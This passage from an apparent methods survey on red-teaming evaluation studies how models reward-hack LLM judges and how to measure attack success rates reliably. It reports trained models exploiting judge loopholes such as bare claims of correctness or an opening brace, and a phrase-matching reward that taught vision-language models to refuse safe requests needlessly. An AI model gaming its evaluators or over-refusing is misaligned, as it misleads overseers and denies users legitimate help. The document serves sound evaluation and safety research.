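### Which mistakes training finds first

A judge may have many flaws, and training won't necessarily find the worst one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one it would find. Working on mathematics rather than red-teaming, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve problems with whole-number answers, with a judge model's verdict on each answer as the only reward. A separate rule-based program checked the answers without affecting the training, so the researchers knew which of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

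Judges of this kind sometimes accept an answer that consists only of an opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 such patterns and measured how often each judge accepted them. They multiplied this by how often the model produced the pattern before training:

exposure = propensity × FPR

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time receives about three rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time receives about one.

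The main experiment had 36 runs with seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 of them. In all 12, the first pattern exploited had the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. It had typically collected a few hundred rewards before exploitation set in.

A judge can do well on a standard test set and still be easy to exploit. One judge was right on 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers, while the model it was built from, also used as a judge, was right on 93.3%. On hard problems, training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate one in only one of three, because the more accurate judge accepted some of the patterns far more often.

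In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern. Each time, training exploited another pattern instead, and in three of the four runs it was the predicted one. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first. Exposure doesn't predict these replacements because it describes only the model at the start of training.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method scores each answer relative to seven others to the same problem, so an accepted answer earns more when the judge rejects most of the group. If *q* is the share the judge accepts, the advantage of an accepted answer (its score relative to the group) is:

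√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

This is about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts two-thirds, so false successes count most when real ones are rare. If the same holds for red-teaming attackers that learn from group comparisons, judge overfitting will be most likely against the safest targets. An evaluator might then measure a misleadingly high ASR for a robust model and a more accurate one for a weak model.

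The experiment made exploitation much more likely than normal. The untrained model almost never produced the patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to. In the main runs, about a quarter of the examples in a preliminary round of training contained the patterns. Three runs without them showed no exploitation, much as one red-teaming training run showed little reward hacking. In six further runs, only 3% to 3.8% of the examples contained a pattern, and exposure still predicted which pattern the model exploited first in every run. The study therefore provides strong evidence about which flaw a model exploits first in training, but little about how often models exploit one at all.

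### Rewards that don't check the picture

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the problem in vision-language models. The models were being trained to answer safe requests about images and refuse risky ones, so this isn't red-teaming either. But most of the rewards were computed without the image, so they had the same weakness as a text judge in a multimodal attack.

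The simplest reward detected refusals by matching phrases. It gave 3 points for refusing a risky request and −3 for answering one, and 1.5 points for answering a safe request and −1.5 for refusing one. A model that can't tell risky requests from safe ones scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is more than one in three. The reward therefore encouraged the model to refuse too often, which made it less useful. A second reward added points for using words from a reference answer. A third also gave points for mentioning items from a list of what the image showed, and deducted points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

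Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes and had a much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, classify the results. It labelled an answer as reward hacking if, for example, it refused needlessly or ignored the question. The table shows the share of answers with this label on requests that were clearly safe or clearly risky:

| Model size (parameters) | Refusals only | With reference words | With reference words and image items |
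|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models and better rewards both helped, but neither removed the problem. Under the simplest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model answered 54.9% of requests worse than it had before reinforcement learning. Borderline requests raised the smallest model's rate from 42.6% to 48.1%.

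The check on image items raised the rate for every model size. A model could earn the bonus by naming objects without using them to answer the question. The increases were small. For the smallest model, 2.2 points is about seven answers out of 320 test requests. But chance is unlikely to explain an increase at every size.

In another experiment, the models answered questions about charts, and the 235-billion-parameter model checked whether each answer fitted the image. The check lowered the rate of reward hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the different result to the more reliable check, but the task had also changed. The same large model also supplied part of the reward and was the study's standard evaluator, so some of the improvement may be overfitting to it.

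The clearest case of a reward rising with little real improvement also involved charts. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only the answer's format, the reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold.

They also argue that reinforcement learning creates new failures. Their evidence comes only from answers that scored higher than the earlier model's answers to the same requests. In several settings, reward hacking was more common among these answers than among all answers, so the reward was favoring bad answers. But this comparison doesn't show whether the earlier answers were just as bad. The drop in quality after training is better evidence, though a model, not people, rated quality too.

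### False wins in a red-teaming loop

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* studies text attacks on the safeguards of a financial-services system. Chengming Liu and colleagues found that some apparent successes had nothing to do with the target's weaknesses. For instance, a safeguard may be unavailable, or designed to let messages through when it fails. Any attack sent during the outage then appears to have got past the safeguard and earns a reward.

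Their scorer gives each response a compliance score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the attack fully succeeded, and the reward is 1 minus that score. If the target returns nothing or the software can't read the scorer's output, the episode receives a score of 1, which means no reward. The system then removes the episode from the training batch and records it separately.

Both steps are necessary. The first keeps a technical failure from counting as a win, and the second keeps it from counting as a failed attack, which would train the attacker to avoid a method that might have worked. Likewise, counting invalid attempts as failures in the final ASR would make an unreliable service look safe. A report can avoid this by giving the number of invalid attempts separately.

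The attacker can also win without doing the task. In one test, it has to slip a given piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. If it leaves the number out or changes a digit, the detector finds nothing and the attack looks successful. The system therefore gives no credit unless the original value is present. That check can also make mistakes, since a simple text comparison would reject a number written with unusual characters that a person could still read.

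A judge may also give credit for the wrong goal. An attacker seeking one kind of forbidden advice might get a response that breaks a different rule. That response may be a real failure of the target, but it doesn't achieve the goal. If the judge rewards it, the attacker learns to pursue whichever violation is easiest, and the ASR for the original goal rises. The scorers for specific policies check each response against the selected goal and reject successes that belong to another goal.

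Even so, some errors remained. From the recorded verdicts of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the researchers picked 274 declared successes whose written explanations suggested that the judge had credited the wrong goal. One of the researchers reviewed them and found that none had achieved the selected goal. These cases show that the judge awarded false wins, but they can't be used to estimate how common false wins were, because the researchers had looked for suspicious cases. A second reviewer might have disagreed on some of them.

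Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, rejected 223 of the 274 false wins, or 81.4%. This figure alone doesn't show that Jev is a good judge, because a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100%. On a broader set of recorded responses, Jev accepted only 66.5% of the successes that Opus had declared. The rest may include both more of Opus's mistakes and real successes that Jev missed. Another model, Laya, matched Opus 92.3% of the time after training on its verdicts, but it may also have learned to repeat Opus's errors. The researchers didn't test Laya on the 274 false wins, and they didn't retrain the attacker with either model as its judge.

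## Scoring the final result with a separate evaluator

A research team can't remove every flaw from the judge that guides its search, but it can keep those flaws from determining the published attack success rate by scoring the results with a different judge, the final evaluator. The attacker never receives the final evaluator's verdicts.

### The procedure

1. Before any search, write down the success criterion and choose the final evaluator, including its model version, instructions, inputs and score threshold.
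2. Divide the goals into a development set and a test set.
3. Train and tune the attacker on the development goals, using only the search judge.
4. Run the finished attack on each test goal with a fixed budget, again using only the search judge.
5. Pick one response per goal by a rule chosen in advance, such as the highest score from the search judge.
6. Save those responses and change nothing from then on.
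7. Have the final evaluator score each saved response once. The ASR is the share it accepts.

Step 5 needs a rule for goals on which the search judge never declared a success. The team can count them as failures or submit the highest-scored response to the separate evaluator. Either works if the team decides beforehand and applies the same rule to every attack.

The team also has to decide whether to score the target's saved response or to save only the input and generate a new response for final scoring. Suppose a search sends the same request 100 times and gets one real success. The saved response would count as a success, but if the team sends the request again, the target will probably refuse. Scoring saved responses measures whether the search ever achieved the goal, while scoring new ones measures how reliably the attack works. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) saves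 the inputs and generates new responses, but it has the target always choose its most likely next word, so the same input should give the same response and the choice makes little difference.

The final evaluator scores each response only once. A language model may give different verdicts on the same text, so asking again after every rejection would amount to another search. The evaluator's version also has to stay fixed. Mazeika and colleagues therefore prefer classifiers with public weights, because a company can change or withdraw a closed model without warning.

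### How many false successes remain

Take the target from the previous section that never complies, and a search judge that mistakes 1% of its responses for successes. After 100 attempts per goal, the search judge has declared a false success on 63% of the goals. The final evaluator receives one response for each of these. If it also errs on 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent of the search judge's, it accepts 1% of the 63%. The false ASR is then about 0.6%. (It would be 1% if the team also submitted responses for the other 37% of goals.)

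More generally, if the team submits only responses that the search judge accepted:

false ASR = [1 − (1 − FPR)^*K*] × *r*

The bracketed term is the search judge's false ASR after *K* attempts, and *r* is the share of those false successes that the final evaluator also accepts. If the two judges' errors are independent, *r* is the final evaluator's false positive rate. If the same judge does both jobs and always gives the same verdict on the same output, *r* is 1.

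| Search judge's errors that the final evaluator repeats (*r*) | False ASR after 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 0.6% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 31.7% |
| 90% | 57.1% |
| 100% (same judge) | 63.4% |

A final evaluator that repeats half of the search judge's errors therefore leaves a false ASR of about 32%, half the original rate.

The usual agreement figures are of very little use for estimating *r*. Two judges that each err on 1% of safe responses agree on 98% of those responses if their errors are independent, and on 99% if they share half of their errors. But the false ASR is 0.6% in the first case and 32% in the second. To estimate *r*, a team has to collect responses that the search judge wrongly accepted and count how many of them the final evaluator accepts too.

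The protection also depends on scoring only one response per goal. If the final evaluator scores all 100 responses and any positive counts as a success, it has 100 chances to make a mistake, and the false ASR returns to 63% even with fully independent errors.

An attacker that learns can also change *r*. Suppose the search judge overrates long answers and answers that begin with "Sure", while the final evaluator has only the second weakness. The final evaluator will reject nearly all the false successes if training exploits length, but accept nearly all of them if training exploits "Sure". A separate evaluator therefore protects a result only from flaws it doesn't share with the search judge.

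### Real successes that the search loses

Even an independent final evaluator can give a rate that is too low. The other target from the previous section complies half the time on 20 of 100 goals and never on the rest. After 100 attempts per goal, the search judge had marked about 71 goals as successes, of which 19.8 were real. A final evaluator with the same error rates (a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%) would accept 17.8 of the real successes and 0.5 of the false ones. The resulting ASR of 18.3% is slightly below the true 20%, but much closer to it than the search judge's 71%. If the final evaluator also accepted half of the search judge's false successes, the ASR would be 43%.

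A worse search judge can lower the ASR far more. Suppose a target complies on 5% of attempts at every goal, so that an attacker with a perfect judge would achieve 99% of the goals within 100 attempts. If the attacker's search judge instead has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, it declares a real success on 4.5% of attempts and a false one on 4.75%. False successes end the search slightly more often than real ones, so only 49% of the submitted responses are real successes, and that is the ASR even a perfect final evaluator would report.

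That figure correctly describes what this attacker achieves with this search judge, but it understates by half how many goals an attacker could achieve against the target in 100 attempts.

One remedy is to let the search continue and submit several responses per goal. If it submitted five responses that the search judge had accepted, about 96% of the goals would have at least one real success among them. But the final evaluator would then have five chances to err on each goal. With an FPR of 1%, it could report an ASR of up to 4.9% for a target that never complies. The number of submissions is a compromise between the two errors, and the team should choose it before looking at any final scores.

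More submissions don't help if the search judge always misses the same kind of success. For example, if it rejects every harmful answer written as a story, the search discards those answers, and they never reach a final evaluator that would have recognized them as harmful.

### HarmBench's two classifiers

HarmBench is a clear early example of this design. Mazeika and colleagues argued that attack and defense developers both put pressure on a success measure by trying to improve their scores on it. They found that several earlier papers had evaluated attacks with the same measure the attacks had optimized, and warned that this could lead to substantial gaming.

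Mazeika and colleagues trained separate classifiers for development and testing. The test classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2 13B, gives the final verdicts, and developers may not use it while building a method. They use a validation classifier instead, which is based on a different model, Mistral 7B. The validation classifier agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, compared with 93.2% for the test classifier. The researchers also split the goals into 100 for validation and 410 for testing, and barred developers from tuning on the test goals or on rewordings of them.

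One preliminary test of candidate classifiers used three kinds of unusual response: refusals that turned into compliance, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful responses that answered a different request. Many previously used classifiers did poorly. This kind of test helps in choosing a final evaluator because an adaptive search is likely to produce odd responses.

However, the two classifiers are not fully independent, because the validation classifier was trained on half of the examples used to train the test classifier. A labelling mistake in that half, or a type of response missing from the whole set, could cause errors in both. Their different base models may reduce these shared errors, but the accuracy figures alone can't show by how much.

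The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which helped develop HarmBench, lists three classifiers on its download page, *HarmBench Classifiers* (2024): a test classifier, a validation classifier and one for the benchmark's 110 multimodal goals. The page lists no validation classifier for the multimodal goals, so anyone attacking a vision-language model has to find another judge for the search or use the final evaluator for both the search and the final scoring. The multimodal classifier is built on Llama 2 13B, which reads only text, so it can't check a response against the image.

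The page shows about 155,000 downloads for the test classifier and 5,000 for the validation classifier. Many users probably only wanted to score finished attacks, but a ratio of 30 to 1 gives little reason to think that using a separate classifier during development has become standard practice.

Generation Exploitation, from about the same time as HarmBench, also used one model to choose responses and another to judge them, so HarmBench may not have been the first to separate these roles.

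### What published systems separate

A paper can truthfully report separate judges when only the wording of the prompt has changed. The table shows what differs in five cases.

| Evaluation | During training or search | Final evaluator | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (Mazeika and colleagues) | Mistral 7B classifier | Llama 2 13B classifier | Base model, part of the training data |
| Generation Exploitation | Trained scoring model | Classifier trained the same way | Training examples |
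| *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, familiar goals | Qwen3-8B or the target itself, with written questions | Qwen3-235B with the same questions | Model |
| The same attacker, new goals | As above | Programmed detectors | Method of judging |
| *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, giving grades | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answering yes or no | Prompt |

The strongest separation is in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, by researchers at NVIDIA, though it deals only with text. For each training goal, a large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for detecting a success, and a judge used them to reward the attacker. For goals that the attacker had not trained on, the researchers used detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. Most of these detectors search a response for particular patterns of text, so they work quite differently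 from a language model with a rubric.

Training raised the average ASR from 33.9% to 85% on familiar goals, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new ones. The researchers changed the goals and the evaluator together, so the smaller gain isn't necessarily due to judge overfitting. The new goals may have been harder, or the detectors may have missed more real successes. Scoring both sets of goals with both methods would have helped separate these explanations.

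The same project shows what can happen without a separate evaluator. In early experiments, the researchers used a garak detector as the reward. The detector for malicious software only checked whether the response contained code, and the attacker learned to ask for a vaguely described security script, which often produced code. After switching to many goals and model-written questions, the researchers read samples and found no significant examples of reward hacking, though this doesn't rule out subtler cases. The switch also changed several things at once, and the researchers partly credit the variety of instructions and rewards.

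Using the detector only at the end removed the attacker's incentive to exploit it, but didn't make it more accurate. It could still count harmless code as a success, and it rejected some responses that did contain code, for example because it had no patterns for the programming language. A final evaluator therefore needs to be accurate as well as separate.

The final evaluator also has to measure the same thing as the search judge. On some of the new goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker had an ASR of zero because the instructions no longer matched what the detector checked. In one case, the detector looked for a link inside an image, but the instructions didn't make clear that the response needed an image. The low rate came from this mismatch, not from the target's safeguards. HarmBench's criterion could cause a similar problem. It counts a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour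 as a success even if the result contains errors, so a search judge that requires a correct result would discard responses that the final evaluator would accept.

*Visual Exclusivity Attacks* uses Claude 4.5 Sonnet to grade the attacker's success and progress during training, then uses the same model with a different prompt to give a yes-or-no verdict on the result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is also one of the eight targets, so it grades its own answers in that case. If it misjudges a type of response, changing the prompt may not correct the error.

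The final prompt contains the harmful goal and the response but not the image, even though the paper's criterion requires instructions that draw on what the image shows. A judge that can't see a diagram can check whether an answer mentions specific parts and positions, but not whether they match the diagram.

The researchers trained the attacker on 80 cases and tested it on 320, of which 214 had requests that were new to it. With Claude as the target, the ASR was 45.3% on the new requests and 48.1% on familiar requests paired with new images, so the attacker had clearly learned more than a few memorized requests. But the comparison can't show whether the attacker overfit to the judge, because the same judge scored both groups, and an attack that exploits the judge's flaws would carry over to new requests.

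### Evidence that judges share their mistakes

Several studies have had a separate judge score the results of an attack, and the success rate usually changed little. The attack may have exploited few of the errors made by the judge used during the search, or the separate judge may make the same errors.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* repeated part of the Generation Exploitation experiment with 100 requests. In one version, the judge scored every response, and a goal counted as achieved if the judge accepted any of them. In the other, a separate scoring model first chose one response, and the judge scored only that one. Using the separate model reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only modestly.

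Some reduction was likely however good the scoring model was. The chosen response is one the judge could have accepted in the first version, so the rate could only fall or stay the same. A fall may mean that the judge had fewer chances to wrongly accept a response, or that the scoring model didn't choose a response that was a real success. The ASR alone doesn't show which of these happened.

The small size of the fall is also hard to interpret because the scoring model and the judge had the same kind of training, on different examples from the same source. Huang and colleagues noticed that their judge accepted some responses containing only a technical marker, and they filtered these out. A scoring model with the same flaw would have ranked such responses highly and passed them to the judge. The attack also involved no learning, so the experiment provides some evidence about choosing among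 many responses but little about an attacker that has trained on a judge's scores.

In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, using a second judge lowered the ASR only from 82.0% to 81.1%. This result has the same ambiguity. It makes a large effect from errors specific to one judge less likely, but doesn't rule out errors that both judges share.

In *Visual Exclusivity Attacks*, three other models judged 400 of the attacks, half of them from the trained attacker, and agreed with Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 97.8% to 99.0%. If the sample had the same success rates as the main experiment, about a third of the attacks succeeded, so a judge that called every attack a failure would have agreed with Claude on only about two-thirds. The much higher agreement suggests that training didn't mainly exploit quirks peculiar to Claude, since the other models should then have disagreed more often.

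The researchers used the other reward models only to score finished attacks and did not train an attacker with any of them as the judge. Their conclusion that the attack is robust to the choice of reward model therefore goes too far.

Claude agreed with the human annotators less often than with the other models. Its verdict on whether a response gave usable harmful instructions matched the human majority in 88.5% of 400 cases, which leaves about 46 disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with Claude only about 9 times and GPT-4o about 4 times. If both comparisons used the same verdicts from Claude, Gemini must have matched Claude rather than the human majority in at least 37 of those 46 cases, and GPT-4o in at least 42. The annotators may have been wrong in some of these cases, but if they were mostly right, the other two models made most of the same errors as Claude, and re-scoring with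 either would have removed few of them.

Figures from *A Coin Flip for Safety* support this, since its judges scored only responses that another judge had already flagged. Half of those responses were harmful, so accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. If the paper's average accuracy of 57% applies to this sample, the judges' TPR was only 14 percentage points above their FPR. A final evaluator with the same gap that kept 90% of the real successes would also keep 76% of the false ones. In the 1% example, that would leave a false ASR of about 48%.

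The exact figures would differ elsewhere, but they show that a final evaluator's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to what it will remove, because the search judge has already rejected the easy cases.

### Choosing a more independent evaluator

Using models from different companies can reduce shared errors, but it isn't enough. The judges may still have learned from similar data, follow the same flawed rubric, or lack the same information.

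In the earlier dog example, a judge given only the written goal and the answer counted a success even if the picture showed carrot sticks instead of chocolates. A second text-only judge from another company would probably make the same mistake. A final evaluator that receives the picture might catch the error, even if it runs on the same model as the search judge.

For multimodal tests, giving the search judge and the final evaluator different inputs may matter more than using different models for them. The search judge might process only text to save time, as long as the final evaluator receives the request, the media and the response. The drawback described above remains, because if the text judge rejects a bland answer whose meaning depends on the picture, the final evaluator may never receive it.

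Judging the final result by a different method can also help. A pattern detector and a language model will both make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same ones. Pattern detectors, such as those in garak, can find only what someone thought to write down, so they are better at checking whether a model revealed a given phone number than whether it gave dangerous advice.

### Tuning on the final evaluator

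A final evaluator stays separate only as long as its verdicts don't influence the attack, either through the software or through the researchers. Suppose a team finishes an attack, finds its final ASR disappointing, changes the attacker's instructions and checks again. After enough rounds, the team is using the final evaluator as a search judge, a problem known as leakage.

Ten versions of an attack could all have a true success rate of 20% but different measured ASRs. If the final evaluator has a TPR of 90% for each version, but its FPR ranges from 1% to 15% because some versions make the target write in a style that the evaluator overrates, the measured ASRs range from 18.8% to 30%. A team that keeps the version with the highest measured ASR would then choose the one with the highest FPR, even though it is no more effective than the others.

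Testing the chosen version on new goals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the evaluator overrates the style on every goal and the ASR would be about 30% again. New goals reveal when an attack did well on the old ones by luck. A team needs both unseen goals and an evaluator that wasn't used to choose the version, which is why HarmBench splits its classifiers as well as its goals.

The NVIDIA researchers used Qwen3-235B with the written questions to choose among versions of their trained attacker. They then used the same model and questions to score the familiar goals, so the 85% comes from an evaluator that had helped select the winner. The 29.4% on new goals is cleaner because the separate detectors took no part in that selection. Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the new goals, but presenting that as the main result because it was higher would have meant using the final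 evaluator to choose the attacker.

Leakage can also happen before a project begins, if a team trains its search judge on the final evaluator's verdicts to save money or make the search more efficient. The search judge then learns the final evaluator's mistakes along with its standards, and the attacker can exploit those mistakes without querying the final evaluator.

The same problem develops more slowly with public evaluators. Once many papers use one classifier, researchers learn which attacks score well on it and build on those. The field can adapt to the classifier this way even if every team follows the rules. A benchmark can limit this by replacing its classifier from time to time, but new scores are then not directly comparable with old ones. Within a project, a team can record every use of the final evaluator and switch to a fresh one if the results have led them to change the attack.

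### Combining several judges

How well an ensemble of judges reduces errors depends on the voting rule that combines their verdicts and on how many errors the judges share.

If three judges each have an FPR of 1% and their errors are independent, all three will accept the same safe response about once in a million times. Requiring a unanimous vote would then almost eliminate false successes, even over 100 attempts. But if all three judges share half of their errors, the ensemble's FPR can't fall below 0.5%. After 100 attempts, it will have declared a false success on at least 39% of the goals, compared with 63% for a single judge. Following the single judge with a final evaluator that also has a 1% FPR, but independent errors, would reduce the false ASR from 63% to 0.6%.

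A unanimous vote also rejects some real successes. If each of three judges has a TPR of 90% and their misses are independent, all three accept a real success only 73% of the time. A majority vote accepts one 97% of the time, but it doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

Counting a response as a success when any judge accepts it makes false successes more common. TRUST-VLM uses this rule with two moderation models. If two judges made independent errors and each had an FPR of 1%, the false ASR after 100 attempts would be 87%.

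If an ensemble steers the search, the attacker can adapt to it just as it would to a single judge. The vote blocks attacks that fool only one member, so the search favors attacks that exploit a shared weakness. A similar judge used for a later check is then especially likely to be fooled by the same attacks. A team with three good judges might do better to use two during the search and keep the one least like them for the final score.

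## Checking the evaluator against human labels and correcting the rate

A team won't know its final evaluator's error rates until people read some of the responses it scored. This audit also lets the team correct the reported attack success rate (ASR) to estimate the true one.

### Which responses to label

The human-labelled responses should come from the batch used to calculate the published rate, with the same target, search and media. The accuracy figures in a judge's own paper usually come from responses that are easier to judge than these, because the adaptive search has already filtered most of the plain refusals from this batch.

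Even a change of subject can make a judge much less reliable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade exam answers written by Gemma 3 12B. On math questions, the judge's true positive rate (TPR) was 40 percentage points above its false positive rate (FPR). On biology questions, the gap was 9 points and its confidence interval included zero, the value at which verdicts carry no information.

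For a multimodal target, annotators need the request, the media and the whole response, even if the evaluator received less. An annotator who read "Yes, that's fine" without knowing about the dog and the chocolates would call the response harmless, as a text-only judge would, and the audit would miss the judge's error.

The audit also has to sample the same unit that the rate counts, either responses or goals. The two are equivalent if each goal has one saved response. But if a goal counts as achieved when the evaluator accepts any of 80 responses, a false positive rate measured on single responses will be far lower than the false positive rate for goals.

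### Running the audit

The team draws one random sample from the declared successes and another from the declared failures. Checking the second sample takes extra work, but without it the team can't find successes that the evaluator missed. The team then shuffles the two samples together and hides the verdicts from the annotators, who may look for reasons to agree if they know that a classifier flagged a response.

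Several annotators label each response independently, using the written success criterion. The report should give their level of agreement from before they discuss any labels, for example as Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. A rule chosen in advance, such as a majority vote or a decision by another expert, then settles the disputes. If the report also gives the number of disputes, readers can work out how much the rate would change if every disputed label were reversed.

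Software can corrupt human labels after the review. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a legal-review system in which a program converted reviewers' feedback into labels. If a certain phrase was missing, the program recorded "no violation", even when the reviewer's comment described one. Keeping the comments alongside the labels makes such mistakes easier to find.

Suppose an evaluator scores one response for each of 400 goals, accepting 120 and rejecting 280. Annotators read all 120 declared successes and a random fifth of the declared failures:

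| | Real successes | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Declared successes (120 of 120 labelled) | 90 | 30 |
| Declared failures (56 of 280 labelled) | 2 | 54 |

Each labelled response in the second row represents five responses, so the estimates for all 280 declared failures are 10 missed successes and 270 real failures. The TPR is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the FPR is 30 out of 300, or 10%. Without the weighting, the TPR would be calculated as 98% and the FPR as 36%, so an audit report should state how many responses each group contained and how many the annotators read.

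### Working back to the true success rate

As shown earlier, the TPR, the FPR and the true success rate (here *a*) together determine the expected ASR:

ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives ASR − FPR = (TPR − FPR) × *a*, and therefore:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the ASR is 0.30, so *a* = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

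For the audited batch, the formula only repeats the table's estimate of 100 real successes in 400 goals. It becomes useful when the team applies the same error rates to unlabelled responses, such as those from another 4,000 goals, though the error rates may be different there.

Suppose a team measures the FPR on ordinary responses, where the evaluator wrongly accepts only 1%, but the FPR on responses from the search is 10%. The formula then gives (0.30 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 33%. The true rate is 25%, so the corrected figure is further off than the raw 30%.

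The formula also becomes unreliable when the TPR is close to the FPR, because it divides by their difference. The judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had a gap of about 14 points. With a TPR of 57% and an FPR of 43%, an ASR of 45% corrects to 14%, while an ASR of 48% corrects to 36%. A three-point change in the ASR, which could easily be due to chance, moves the corrected rate by 21 points. If the ASR is below the FPR, the formula gives a negative success rate, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Fiedler recommends treating any estimate from such a weak judge with caution, whichever correction is used.

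### Multiplying by precision

A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the evaluator's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. In the example, 90 of the 120 declared successes are real, so the result is 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5%. This leaves out the estimated 10 successes that the evaluator missed. The complete calculation adds them back:

*a* = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × *u*

Here *u* is the share of declared failures that are real successes (10 out of 280, or 3.6%). The second part adds 2.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 25%.

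The product of ASR and precision equals TPR × *a*, so it can't exceed the true rate *a* except through sampling error. It is therefore a reasonable lower estimate when a team has labelled only the declared successes. With a TPR of 50%, however, it would be only half the true rate.

Precision measured on a sample has its own margin of error. For *k* labelled declared successes and a measured precision *P*, the 95% margin is roughly:

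1.96 × √(*P*(1 − *P*) / *k*)

With 200 human labels and a measured precision of 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 50 labels it is about 13 points, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 900 labels.

Missed successes can add more uncertainty than false ones. In the example, annotators read every declared success, so the precision for that batch is exact if their labels are right. But they found 2 real successes among 56 declared failures, so the share of declared failures that were really successes could be anywhere from under 1% to about 12%. This means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so any further labelling should go to the declared failures.

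### A confidence interval for the corrected rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn the 1978 correction into a full procedure. The evaluator scores *n* responses, which gives the ASR. People label a separate set that the evaluator has also scored, containing *m₁* real successes and *m₀* real failures. The real successes give the TPR, the real failures give the FPR, and the formula above gives *a*. The variance of the result is approximately:

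Var(*a*) = [ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m₀* + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m₁*] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term comes from scoring a limited number of responses, and the second and third come from estimating the FPR and TPR with a limited number of labels. Dividing by the squared gap enlarges all three when the evaluator is weak.

With an ASR of 30% on 400 responses, a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 10% and 100 labels of each kind, the corrected rate is 25%. Its standard error is 4.1 points, which gives a margin of about 8 points. A team that treated the evaluator as perfect would report 30% with a margin of 4.5 points, a narrower interval that excludes the corrected rate.

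For the final interval, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group of labels, and about two imaginary acceptances and two imaginary rejections to the scored responses. Otherwise, an evaluator that made no errors on ten labels would appear perfect, with no uncertainty. They also shift the interval slightly and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.

The variance formula shows which kind of label would reduce the variance most. In the example, uncertainty about the FPR contributes nine times as much to the variance as uncertainty about the TPR. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten responses of each kind, then using the estimated error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Labelling 150 real failures and 50 real successes, instead of 100 of each, would reduce the margin only from 8.1 to 7.7 points, because the 400 scored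 responses also contribute error.

A red team can't easily follow this advice, because it doesn't know which responses are real successes until people have read them. If it samples by verdict instead, as in the table above, it needs the weights, and the variance formula no longer applies as written. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the estimate for each one. The team can adapt this to its own sampling plan.

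In one example, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 200 labels are enough for an interval shorter than 10 points. But the judge's false positive rate and the raw rate are both 30%, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. With the same judge and 200 evenly divided labels, the interval for a corrected rate of 33% would be about 21 points wide, even with unlimited scored responses. Two hundred labels may therefore be far too few for a typical attack success rate.

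The procedure allows the share of successes to differ between the labelled and unlabelled responses, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same. Equal rates are a strong assumption in red-teaming, because a search that adapts to a judge may find responses on which similar judges make more errors. The interval also treats the human labels as correct, so it doesn't include uncertainty from disagreements among annotators.

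### Using a few human labels with many automated ones

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the evaluator's verdicts to adjust the result. Fiedler gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

*a* = *H* + λ × (*E* − *E*ₗ)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *H* is the success rate according to people in the labelled sample.
- *E* is the success rate according to the evaluator in the full set.
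- *E*ₗ is the success rate according to the evaluator in the labelled sample.
- λ controls how much the evaluator's verdicts count, and the method chooses it to reduce the variance.

Suppose people label 100 randomly chosen responses and find 22 successes. The evaluator accepted 27 of the same 100 responses but 30% of the full set, so the sample probably contains slightly too few successes. With λ at 0.7, the estimate rises from 22% to 22 + 0.7 × (30 − 27), or 24.1%.

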